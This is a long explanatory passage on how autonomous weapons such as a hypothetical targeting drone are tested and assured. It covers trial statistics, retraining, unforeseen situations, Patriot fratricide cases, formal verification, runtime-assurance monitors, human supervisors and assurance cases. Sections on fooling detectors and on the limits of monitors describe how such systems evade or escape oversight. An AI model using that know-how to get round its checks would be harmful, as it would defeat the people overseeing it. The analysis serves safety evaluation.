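Strigini (2025) told a workshop that setting out the probabilities formally can show that one claim is outlandish while a similar, more modest claim may be provable with some extra evidence. For the drone, "it never attacks civilian vehicles" is outlandish, but an army could test the claim that "it attacks the wrong target less than 1% of the time, by day, over farmland like this."

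### When the model is retrained

Suppose the drone passes its 299 trials, and the developers then retrain its classifier with 500 new photographs of lorries. Strictly speaking, the trials are evidence only about the old version. An engineer who changes ordinary software can often point to the lines that changed and argue that the rest still works, but retraining can alter any of the numbers inside a neural network, so better results on lorries may come with worse results on buses. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI systems, warns that even repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

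*Regression testing* means rerunning earlier tests on the new version to see whether anything has got worse. It can show that the drone still handles the old cases, but it doesn't establish a new error rate. The old cases are also poor evidence if developers have since used them for training.

Testers can recover more by showing both versions the same fresh recordings. If a trial is now one vehicle in a recording, the new version can be wrong only where the old version was wrong or where the two disagree:

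new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old version judged 299 vehicles without an error, so its error rate is below 1%. If the two versions then agree on 2,995 other vehicles, their rate of disagreement is below 0.1%, and the new version's error rate is below 1.1%. The confidence in this last figure is at least 90% rather than 95%, because either of the first two bounds could be wrong. The comparison takes little work because nobody has to determine the right answer for the 2,995 vehicles.

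But the developers presumably retrained the model to change its behavior. If the versions disagree on 60 of the 2,995 vehicles, the limit rises to about 3.5% unless someone examines those 60 and finds that the new version was right. A recording also can't show what the camera would have seen if the new version had steered the drone elsewhere.

The Department of Defense requires test teams to say when and how often a model is trained, and what regression testing and validation each training needs. Programme managers must also define what will trigger further operational testing after fielding. The department tells testers to automate regression testing as far as possible, which makes it easier to keep up with frequent updates.

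### The data developers never see

The department's manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | To check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | To measure the trained model | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | To measure how it copes with realistic and unfamiliar conditions | No |

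The independent set can't contain any item from the other three sets. It has to draw on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and include both familiar and new kinds of examples. It may be partly or wholly synthetic.

Using the same test set to compare many versions of a classifier can make the best one look more accurate than it is, even if the developers don't cheat. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 2%, and test them all on the same 500 images. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will typically get only four or five images wrong, an apparent error rate of about 0.9%. The developers would pick that version, but its error rate on new images would still be 2%.

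If the testers withhold 500 other images and try only the chosen version on them, the selection can't inflate the score. This protection weakens if developers get the score each time and try again, because they are then selecting on the withheld images too. The department wants the independent set to grow over time, and fresh images would also reduce this problem.

A secret test set isn't necessarily representative. An independent set with many strange cases is good for finding weaknesses, but those cases will probably be more common in the set than in the field. To estimate the drone's error rate in the field, testers still have to weight the results by how common each kind of case is there. If the hidden images come from the same simulator as the training images, both may contain the simulator's mistakes.

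### What 40 live shots can show

Suppose the army can afford 40 live shots, and all of them hit real launchers. The testers can then claim with 95% confidence that the wrong-target rate is below 7.2%. To show that it is below the 3.4% that the commander in the previous section needed, they would have to fire 87 shots without hitting a wrong target.

A drone with a true error rate of 2% has a 45% chance of such a clean record, and one with a rate of 6% has an 8% chance. The record is therefore about five times as likely with the better drone. That is useful if there was already good reason to think the rate was low, but on its own it leaves a lot of doubt.

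Dividing the shots among several conditions makes the estimate for each condition less precise. If ten of the 40 shots were at dusk, the testers can say only that the error rate at dusk is below 26%. One failure among the 40 would raise the upper limit on the overall error rate to 11.3%.

Forty shots are much better for finding common faults. A fault that occurs in one attack in ten has a 98.5% chance of appearing at least once. Forty shots are also enough to measure quantities that vary from shot to shot, such as the distance between the aim point and the impact. The typical error in the estimated spread of the misses would be around 10%, which is small enough to reveal a badly wrong assumption in the weapon effects model.

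Live shots can measure misidentification only if the range also contains things the drone should not attack. If it contains 40 launchers and no lorries, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the drone would attack a lorry. Testers could instead fly the drone unarmed past hundreds of lorries and record which ones it would have attacked. They would need to vary the vehicles, the light and the location, because many lorries seen on one flight don't count as that many independent trials. These flights use up no weapons, so the army could save its 40 live shots for checking what happens after the drone commits to its dive.

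## Situations the testers did not foresee

When the drone completes 299 test attacks without a failure, testers learn only how it handles the situations that came up in those attacks. It will meet other situations in the field, and testers can fail to foresee them for different reasons.

The testers may have listed a condition without testing it. For example, a drone's test team may know about dust storms but have none at the range during the month of testing. This gap is the easiest to manage, because the team can record it and either test the drone in dust later or forbid flights in dust.

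Testers may have tried each condition separately but not in combination. For example, they might have flown a drone at dusk, with a dirty lens, and past lorries parked beside pipes, but never under all three conditions at once.

The testers may not have thought of a situation at all. For example, a travelling fair's folded ride on the back of a lorry might look very like launch rails from above. If nobody has thought of that case, nobody can schedule a test for it or write a rule to cover it.

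### Covering the combinations

If 20 factors affect the drone and each has five settings, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A computer that simulated one every millisecond would need about 3,000 years to simulate them all. The example is plausible. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations, and its list of weather factors alone has ten entries.

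Testers use *combinatorial designs* to reduce the number of tests, on the assumption that most faults need only one or two particular conditions to appear. They test every combination of any two factors at least once, instead of every combination of all 20.

There are 190 pairs of factors, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of settings, for a total of 4,750. Each flight uses one setting of each of the 20 factors, so it covers 190 of these combinations. Covering all 4,750 therefore takes at least 25 flights, and a standard construction does it in 50. Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 125 flights and typically a few hundred.

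The 50 flights can include at most 40% of the three-factor combinations and 8% of the four-factor ones. If the drone attacks a lorry only when the sun is low, the lens is dirty and there is a pipe beside the lorry, the testers will probably miss the fault. They may also miss faults that need only two conditions. Each pair of settings comes up about twice in 50 flights, so a fault that occurs on a fifth of the flights with that pair has only a 36% chance of appearing during the tests.

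Other faults depend on the order of events, such as jamming that starts before the glare, or appear only at a value between two of the five settings. The results also don't give an error rate for the field, because the design includes dusty dusks about as often as clear noons, regardless of how often each occurs there.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can't list the situations they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often such situations will occur. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War. If N is the number of encounters so far, and N₁ is the number that were the only one of their type, then

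chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose the drone has flown past 10,000 vehicles, and 150 of them were of a type that came up only once. The chance that the next vehicle is of an unseen type is about 150 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5%. This is because any of the 10,000 could just as easily have come last, and if one of those 150 had, its type would have been new to the drone.

At a rate of 1.5%, a drone that passes 200 vehicles on a mission has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one of a type that it never met in testing. This needn't be dangerous, since the drone may correctly ignore most unfamiliar vehicles, but the estimate doesn't measure whether it will. The rate also depends on how finely the testers divide vehicles into types. If they count every lorry as the same type, they won't count the folded fairground ride as new.

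The method requires future encounters to come from the same mix as past ones. That's reasonable for farmers, who don't choose trailers based on what the drone has seen, but an enemy might choose disguises that way. Once soldiers find a disguise that works, they can put it on every launcher, and the chance that the next launcher is of an unseen type rises from 1.5% to nearly 100%.

### Several autonomous systems at once

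Other machines can also create situations that testers have never seen. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied a version of adaptive stress testing to a simulated ship with automatic collision avoidance. The search program controlled several other ships nearby. Its strategy worked across different traffic situations and still worked after the researchers replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

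In their experiment the other ships were opponents. Teammates can cause trouble as well.

Two drones might each score how likely a vehicle is to be a target, and add 0.03 to that score whenever the other reports the vehicle. If the first gives a lorry 0.84 and reports it, the second, which had given it 0.85, raises its score to 0.88 and reports back. The first then goes up to 0.87 and sends another report. This raises the second's score to 0.91, high enough for it to attack, even though neither camera has seen anything new. Engineers could easily fix this by having the drones share only their original scores, but tests with one drone would never reveal the problem.

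### When the surroundings change

The Air Force's "confidently wrong" target-recognition program failed when the angle of view changed. This is the most familiar form of distribution shift, in which the same objects look different. Snow or a new camera could affect the drone similarly.

The mix of objects can change too. At harvest there may be three times as many grain lorries on the roads, which lowers the base rate of launchers.

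The correct label for a picture can also change while the picture stays the same. If the enemy starts hiding launchers inside ordinary grain lorries, a photograph correctly labelled "civilian" in June may need a different label in July. More photographs will often fix a problem with snow, but they won't help much here, because a lorry hiding a launcher looks the same on camera as one carrying grain.

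*Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists sensitivity to training data among the challenges that set AI apart from earlier military technology. Commanders can themselves put a system into conditions it wasn't designed for. The Department of Defense notes that soldiers have often used equipment in ways its designers didn't intend. It gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that relies on satellite navigation and was designed for surveillance in a minor conflict, but is then needed in a major one where the enemy blocks the signal.

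A weapon that keeps learning in the field can also change by itself. The department imagines a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and might later avoid a usable dirt road. Such a weapon could also forget rare but important cases from its original training. Test results describe the weapon only as it was when tested, though the department says that these systems aren't yet widespread.

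### Marines under a cardboard box

Eight US Marines gave a well-known demonstration of deliberate deception while working with Squad X, a DARPA programme to give infantry squads AI and autonomous systems as partners. DARPA (2019) describes testing Squad X at a Marine base in the Californian desert. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes the Marines' demonstration in his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

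According to Business Insider, a DARPA team spent six days with the Marines, improving a robot's ability to detect people. The Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another walked along holding fir branches. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that they took only a day to work out that the best approach was not to look like a human.

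This anecdote involves one detector and eight people, and detectors have improved since. Engineers could also add somersaults and boxes to the training data. The Marines had spent a week with the robot, whereas an enemy would normally have to learn a weapon's weaknesses by losing vehicles or capturing a drone. Still, a Good–Turing estimate from the first six days would presumably have been low, since Marines mostly walk, and it would have been useless a day later.

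The robot missed people it should have detected. Deception can also make a weapon attack the wrong target. An enemy who wants to discredit the drone's owner could fit pipes to civilian lorries so that the drone attacks them.

The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, in which troops and software play the enemy, but warns that this portrayal may be based on wrong assumptions. The Marines did well partly because nobody had told them how an enemy should behave.

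### Friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter after misidentifying it as a missile. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy released its findings a year after the shootdown, along with those on three other accidents involving the same carrier group.

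The public record is much fuller for Patriot, an American air and missile defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot when it is in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system over 35 years, says in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the air is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind after 1991, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles.

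On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), although Hawley elsewhere puts it at under ten seconds. FlightGlobal reports that they were also monitoring up to 50 tracks.

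The British board of inquiry found a long chain of contributory causes:

- Patriot's software used a very broad description of anti-radiation missiles, based on types from all over the world rather than those Iraq had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
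- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

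After this, commanders wanted each target checked again before firing. Hawley explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made the launchers ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

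There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. It switched on its seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

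### What the Patriot tests had shown

Much of this was predictable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board's members were "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) adds that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. Software upgrades didn't fully solve the problem, and crew training didn't include the warnings about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

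The first shootdown resulted mostly from known faults that had not been tested in combination. The second was closer to a situation nobody had listed. Commanders had introduced the standby procedure during the war as a safety measure, but it gave an ordinary order a new and lethal effect.

By the usual measure of a missile defence system, Patriot did well. It engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But there were also about 41,000 coalition flights. The two shootdowns are 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, or about one per 20,500 flights. **If the Army had tested Patriot against 1,000 friendly flights at that rate, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no shootdown at all.**

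The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. The Army wrote new software and tested it in 2006. According to Hawley, the simulated battles still produced friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq far too often. He also thought the test crews' poor training weakened the results. The request to release the software nevertheless took little account of the problems with human performance.

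### What a proof can cover

Engineers can check some behaviour without choosing test cases. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precise requirement. According to Sitorus and colleagues, verification proves that a model of the system has the required property for all inputs, while testing checks this only for selected inputs.

Suppose the drone must never hit anything outside its ten-kilometre square. The software lets it attack only parked vehicles that appear to be at least 100 metres inside the boundary. If its position estimate is never wrong by more than 50 metres, and the warhead never lands more than 30 metres from the aim point, every impact will be at least 100 − 50 − 30 = 20 metres inside. This holds for every vehicle at every hour, including the fairground lorry. However, if a jammer shifts the position estimate by 300 metres, the first assumption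 is false and the proof no longer guarantees that every impact will be inside the square.

When software moves between distinct states, such as "searching", "diving" and "aborting", engineers can check it with a *model checker*, a program that explores every state the software can reach. Software with 20 on/off variables has about a million states, and a computer can go through all of them to see whether the drone could ever resume a dive after an order to abort. Larger systems can have too many states to check this way.

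The same approach doesn't work for "this is a civilian". An engineer can write "inside the square" as an inequality, but nobody knows how to write "civilian" as a formula about pixels, which is why engineers train a classifier instead. Sometimes the image doesn't even contain enough information to tell, because a man with a rifle may be a soldier or a shepherd.

Engineers can prove narrower things about a classifier, such as that changing every pixel of one photograph by up to 1% would never change its label. That gives some protection against small disturbances, but the label may have been wrong to begin with, and each new photograph needs its own proof.

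### Finding hazards without running scenarios

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, is a way of examining a design on paper for dangers. The Department of Defense describes four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as an attack on a civilian vehicle. Next they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. Then they ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

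The third step uses four standard questions. For the drone's command to abort a dive, the answers might be these:

| How could the command be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come | A child runs into the road and the drone keeps diving |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The drone breaks off over a village and crashes into a house |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The drone can no longer turn away in time |
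| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The drone pulls up, loses sight of the child and dives again |

Analysts don't have to guess the weather, the vehicle or the enemy's plan to fill in this table. Nor would they have needed to foresee radar interference to find a problem with Patriot's standby procedure. They could have taken the order to make the launchers ready and asked when giving it would be dangerous. One answer is "when the battery is in automatic mode". (This is easier to see afterwards, of course.)

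The department reports that Bowers and Thomas tried the method in 2023 on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The issues included inadequate protection against exceeding the aircraft's limits and unclear rules for handing control between the human and the software.

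The count doesn't show how many accidents the changes prevented. STPA also gives no probabilities, and its results depend heavily on who does the analysis. It complements tests because testers can use it to decide which situations to create.

### Impossible in general, or only without limits

Some of these difficulties suggest that nobody can ever verify an autonomous weapon. There are too many combinations to try, and the list of situations is endless. The most important judgment has no precise specification, and an enemy will look for whatever the testers left out. The Department of Defense partly agrees. It says exhaustive testing of AI models before deployment is impossible, and it expects future autonomous systems to need further testing after the military accepts them.

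The usual reply is that testers have to verify the weapon only for the situations in which commanders may use it. Suppose they may use the drone only by day, in clear weather and over one stretch of desert, against one model of launcher. If these limits fix 14 of the 20 factors and leave the other six with three settings each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations instead of 95 trillion. A simulator could run each one a thousand times.

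This reply is convincing for conditions a commander can choose or measure, such as time of day and location, but much weaker for conditions the enemy controls, because an approval document can't stop a launcher crew from using a cardboard box. The fairground lorry could also drive into the desert, although unusual civilian vehicles should be rarer there.

Limits on a weapon's use work only if commanders keep to them. Patriot began with a rule against using its automatic mode, but the Army abandoned the rule after an apparent success, although, according to Hawley, near misses with friendly aircraft had already been reported during it.

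## Operating limits, onboard monitors and checks after fielding

If testers can't try every situation, commanders can keep the weapon out of many of them. The Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within an area and a period that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator for input. Scharre (2023) points out that the 2023 directive added the limit on area to the existing limit on time. He also notes that it softened the standard of proof, so that testing and training must "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way rather than "ensure" it.

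### What each limit removes

If planners confine the farmland drone to one ten-kilometre square, testers can find out which vehicles drive there. A week of aerial footage might show 40 kinds, compared with several hundred in the whole country, and the testers can fly the drone past all 40.

*Duration.* A drone limited to a half-hour mission at noon needs testing only under a high sun, while one that may circle for six hours also needs testing at dusk. A shorter mission also exposes the drone to fewer vehicles. If 12 lorries pass each hour and the software has a 2% chance of wrongly selecting each one, the chance of at least one wrong selection is 11% in half an hour and 77% in six hours.

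Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack reduces the testing needed, because each type has its own lookalikes. With 12 kinds of target and 30 kinds of civilian vehicle, testers have 360 pairs to compare, but they have only 30 if the weapon may attack just one model of launcher.

Capping the number of attacks a drone can make limits how many mistakes it can make, but doesn't make any single attack more accurate. If 2% of attacks hit a wrong target, a drone that attacks ten times has an 18% chance of at least one such mistake, assuming the attacks are independent. The cap matters more when they aren't independent, because the same glare could make all ten attacks wrong. If the drone can attack only once, testers also don't need to examine what its software does after an explosion, when smoke covers the road and neighbours run out to help.

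A commander might allow attacks only when nobody is within 200 metres of the target. Testers can then leave out crowded markets, but they must measure how well the drone detects people, including those under trees. The commander can avoid relying on this detection by choosing an evacuated strip of land or a closed stretch of sea, provided somebody has checked that the civilians have left.

A drone can follow a time limit using a clock and a cap on attacks by counting them. But it needs its classifier to follow limits that depend on recognizing the permitted target or a nearby civilian, so a classifier error can cause the drone to violate the limit meant to contain that error.

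### When a commander wants more

Suppose the launchers move to a wooded valley outside the square. The Department of Defense tells commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. Senior officials have to review a modified version again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review in an urgent case.

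Much depends on what counts as "substantially" different. A wooded valley probably does, but another square of farmland with slightly different lorries may not. Even a small change in conditions can be risky with machine learning, so good results at noon and at four o'clock don't guarantee a good result at two. The Department of Defense warns that small changes in the input often produce chaotic changes in the output, and that no underlying theory exists for these systems.

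A slower approach is to extend the approval one task at a time. The Department of Defense compares this to how people earn qualifications in stages. The drone might begin with daylight attacks over open fields and gain permission to fly at dusk only after passing separate trials at dusk.

### A simple monitor around complicated software

Orders alone won't keep a drone inside its assigned area if its software malfunctions. *Runtime assurance* blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system is running. It has three parts: an onboard monitor that measures something simple, a rule for taking control away from the main software, and a safe fallback. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that the same measurements always produce the same response.

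In an invented case, the drone is flying straight at the edge of its square at 50 metres per second. It can turn with a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, so

turning radius = speed² ÷ acceleration = 50² ÷ 10 = 250 metres

The fallback is a hard turn inwards, after which the drone circles over the middle of the square. The turn needs 250 metres. The drone covers another 25 metres in the half second the monitor takes to react, and the drone's estimated position may be wrong by 50 metres. The monitor therefore has to take over at least 250 + 25 + 50 = 325 metres from the edge. With a wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the edge, this distance grows to about 414 metres.

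Engineers can prove that this works without knowing why the main software steered towards the edge, as long as the assumptions about wind, position and turning hold. They can also retrain the classifier every week without invalidating the proof, though retraining puts the results of the 299 attack trials in doubt.

If the monitor kept the drone 414 metres from every edge, about 16% of the square would be out of reach. A rule that took account of the drone's heading would let it use some of that area, but would be harder to verify. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. It also notes that the monitor uses computing power and needs its own testing.

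A weapon doesn't always have a safe fallback. A self-driving car can usually stop, but a circling drone eventually runs out of fuel, so planners have to give it an empty field where it can land with its warhead disarmed. In a 45-degree dive at the same speed and turning radius, the drone needs about 73 metres of height to pull out, so for roughly the last two seconds it can't avoid hitting the ground.

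### Why no such monitor exists for misidentification

The boundary monitor compares a measured position with a line on a map. A monitor for misidentification would have to compare the classifier's output with the vehicle's true identity, and if a simple, verifiable program could determine that identity, the engineers would use it in place of the classifier.

Developers can add a second classifier and require both to agree. In the earlier example, with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, the first classifier correctly selected 95% of the launchers and wrongly selected 2% of the other vehicles. Suppose the second correctly approves 90% of launchers and wrongly approves 10% of other vehicles. If the two make unrelated mistakes, together they wrongly select 0.2% of the other vehicles, and about 81% of the drone's selections are real launchers. More realistically, their mistakes would overlap.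 If the second approves 60% of the first one's wrong selections, the combined error rate is 1.2%, and only 42% of the drone's selections are real launchers. Requiring agreement also means the drone finds fewer launchers, about 86% of them instead of 95% if the classifiers' misses are unrelated.

Simple physical checks can prevent some mistakes. A laser can measure a vehicle's length, so the drone can reject anything much shorter than a launcher. That protects a tractor but not a grain lorry as long as a launcher. Engineers can also have the drone refuse to attack when an image looks unlike anything in its training data, but a lorry that resembles the launchers in that data would still pass this check.

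### The supervisor with an abort button

A supervisor watching the video could notice that the "launcher" is full of grain. Suppose a dive lasts ten seconds and the video arrives half a second late. The supervisor takes three seconds to notice the mistake and three to decide, the abort signal takes half a second, and the drone can't pull out in the last two seconds. That leaves one second to spare, which the supervisor would lose by glancing at another drone's video as the dive begins.

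Three seconds may be optimistic. In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. They faced no emergency, so some could probably have gone faster, and pressing an abort button is simpler than resuming driving. But the wide range matters as much as the average, because a slow supervisor could miss the chance to abort.

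Long stretches without incident make people less attentive. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. They began to miss more of these longer jumps within the first half hour. Supervisors of a reliable weapon have a similar job, since they may watch hundreds of correct attacks before a wrong one.

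They may also trust the machine over what they can see for themselves. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events that the aid didn't report, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and accurate instruments. Neither experiment involved a weapon, but the Patriot crews in Iraq, whom the Army had trained to trust their system, also failed to catch its mistakes.

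The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) tells testers to evaluate whether users recognize and react to unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't give a required reaction time. This ability is hard to measure. If 2% of attacks are wrong, a trial with 200 attacks will contain only about four mistakes, too few to show how often the supervisor catches them. Testers can stage more mistakes, but a supervisor who sees a mistake every few minutes will probably stay more alert than a supervisor in the field.

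Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons and the ability to deactivate them in time. She doubts that this will always work, especially when many machines operate at once. As an alternative, she proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work with a weapon in simulations and exercises, then set out in advance what it may do.

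This gives people time to think, but the directive can cover only what they have foreseen. Devitt offers a framework but doesn't specify the limits for any particular weapon. The people who write those limits would still depend on test results.

### One argument from many kinds of evidence

An *assurance case* combines these pieces into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose one for the Pentagon, where several of them work. Its main claim is that the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk while operating within its "defined scope". The claim therefore includes limits on use, and evidence gathered within those limits is little help in judging use outside them.

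A single argument can also expose problems that separate reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may be satisfied even though neither has checked whether a manipulated sensor input could make the robot move dangerously.

Imagine a flying drone that defends a naval harbour against uncrewed speedboats packed with explosives. It may attack only inside a closed zone at the harbour mouth, and a supervisor can abort. The navy claims that it will attack fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian boats that stray into the zone. (All the figures are invented.)

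| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drone doesn't attack outside the zone | A proof of the boundary monitor and 60 test flights |
| At most 5% of straying civilian boats go fast enough to resemble an attacker | A year of harbour radar records |
| The drone mistakes at most 1% of those fast boats for attackers | 300 live passes without an error, and 50,000 simulated ones |
| The supervisor stops 90% of wrong attacks | 27 of 30 staged mistakes in exercises |

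A straying boat comes under attack if it is fast, the drone misidentifies it and the supervisor misses the mistake:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000

This looks twenty times better than the navy needs. With only 30 staged mistakes, the supervisor's true miss rate could be as high as 27%, but even then the result would be about one in 7,500.

The multiplication is the least reliable step, because the navy collected these figures on ordinary days but the drone will fight on a night when the harbour is under attack. Fishing crews will then race for shelter, so perhaps 80% of straying boats will be fast. Spray will cover the camera and the crews will lie flat, so the drone might misidentify 20% of those fast boats. The supervisor, with a screen full of alerts, might miss 70% of the mistakes. The risk to each straying boat would then be 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 11%.

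If only 1% of straying boats arrive on such nights, the overall risk is about one in 860, and the navy's claim is false. **Almost all the danger comes from the 1% of cases in which every safeguard weakens at once.**

The Department of Defense calls such objections "defeaters" and recommends recording them in the case along with the answers. The navy could test the drone at night with dummies lying in moving boats, or install a floating barrier that slows everyone down. It could also forbid attacks while civilian boats are in the zone, but then it couldn't use the drone to attack when it needed it most. The department concedes that it can be hard to determine how much confidence a whole case deserves, because parts of it rest on subjective judgments.

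### Watching the weapon after fielding

Some failures are too rare to appear before the weapon enters service. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that the military keep monitoring fielded systems, test them regularly in realistic scenarios, and have "red teams" try to make them fail. It also wants testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if something goes wrong.

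Returning to an earlier version is quick, but the old software may not recognize the enemy's latest disguise. According to the Department of Defense, officials must verify before approving a weapon that the military can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After a software change, testers have to check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states. A change in how the software moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

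A clear rule for suspending approval makes it harder to explain away bad results. Suppose the army will withdraw the drone if it hits three wrong targets in its first 100 attacks. A drone with a wrong-target rate of 1% has an 8% chance of triggering the rule, and one with a rate of 5% has an 88% chance.

That assumes somebody recognizes every wrong attack. The drone destroys itself and its camera, often over enemy-controlled land, and an analyst who sees a burning vehicle may wrongly record it as a launcher. If the army recognizes only one wrong attack in three, the chance of withdrawing the bad drone falls from 88% to 23%. The investigation of air strikes in northern Iraq found that official counts can miss most of the harm to civilians.

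The army can watch for some warning signs without knowing what each strike actually hit. If the drone used to select three vehicles per flying hour and now selects nine, either more launchers have arrived or something has changed in the traffic, the weather or the camera. An engineer should find out which before the next launch. This monitoring detects changes in the drone's behaviour, so it will miss a mistake the drone has been making since its first day.

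### Combat as a source of test data

War footage shows real smoke, mud and camouflage, which are hard to simulate. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had collected 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022. Engineers can train a classifier on such recordings, or hold some back to test it.

People flew most of those drones, so the footage is better evidence about a classifier than about a weapon that acts alone. Clips of strikes also show mostly what pilots chose to attack. To measure how often software picks the wrong vehicle, engineers need the hours of footage of ordinary traffic between strikes, with the vehicles correctly labeled.

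Ukraine also invites foreign manufacturers to test their weapons at the front. Under a scheme Reuters described in July 2025, companies send their products and train soldiers online, and the soldiers use the weapons and report back. A manufacturer can learn within weeks that Russian jamming defeats its navigation, which might take years to discover on a test range.

Most of the people who bear the risk of this learning don't profit from it. A company that loses a drone gains data, but the soldiers who relied on the drone may lose their position, and civilians near the front, who never agreed to take part in a test, may be killed. Ukraine has a stronger case for accepting this risk than a country at peace would, because it is under attack and people will also die while it waits for a better-tested weapon. That argument doesn't apply to an army that buys the weapon later and uses it in a different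 war.

Success rates reported from the front can also be too high. Suppose soldiers launch 1,000 drones, of which 400 reach a target and 240 hit it. The others fail because of jamming, bad weather or faults, often without sending back a usable recording. If the units submit 200 clips and 190 of them show a hit, the success rate appears to be 95%. The true rate is 60% of the drones that reached a target and 24% of those launched. If 12 of the 240 hits were on the wrong vehicles, any clips of those hits were probably counted as successes too.

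Recordings can favor successes without anyone lying, because soldiers keep the ones that seem worth keeping and manufacturers show customers their best ones. The BBC reported in 2025 that Ukraine also gives units points they can exchange for new equipment when they document hits on video. This encourages units to record more, but mainly their successes.

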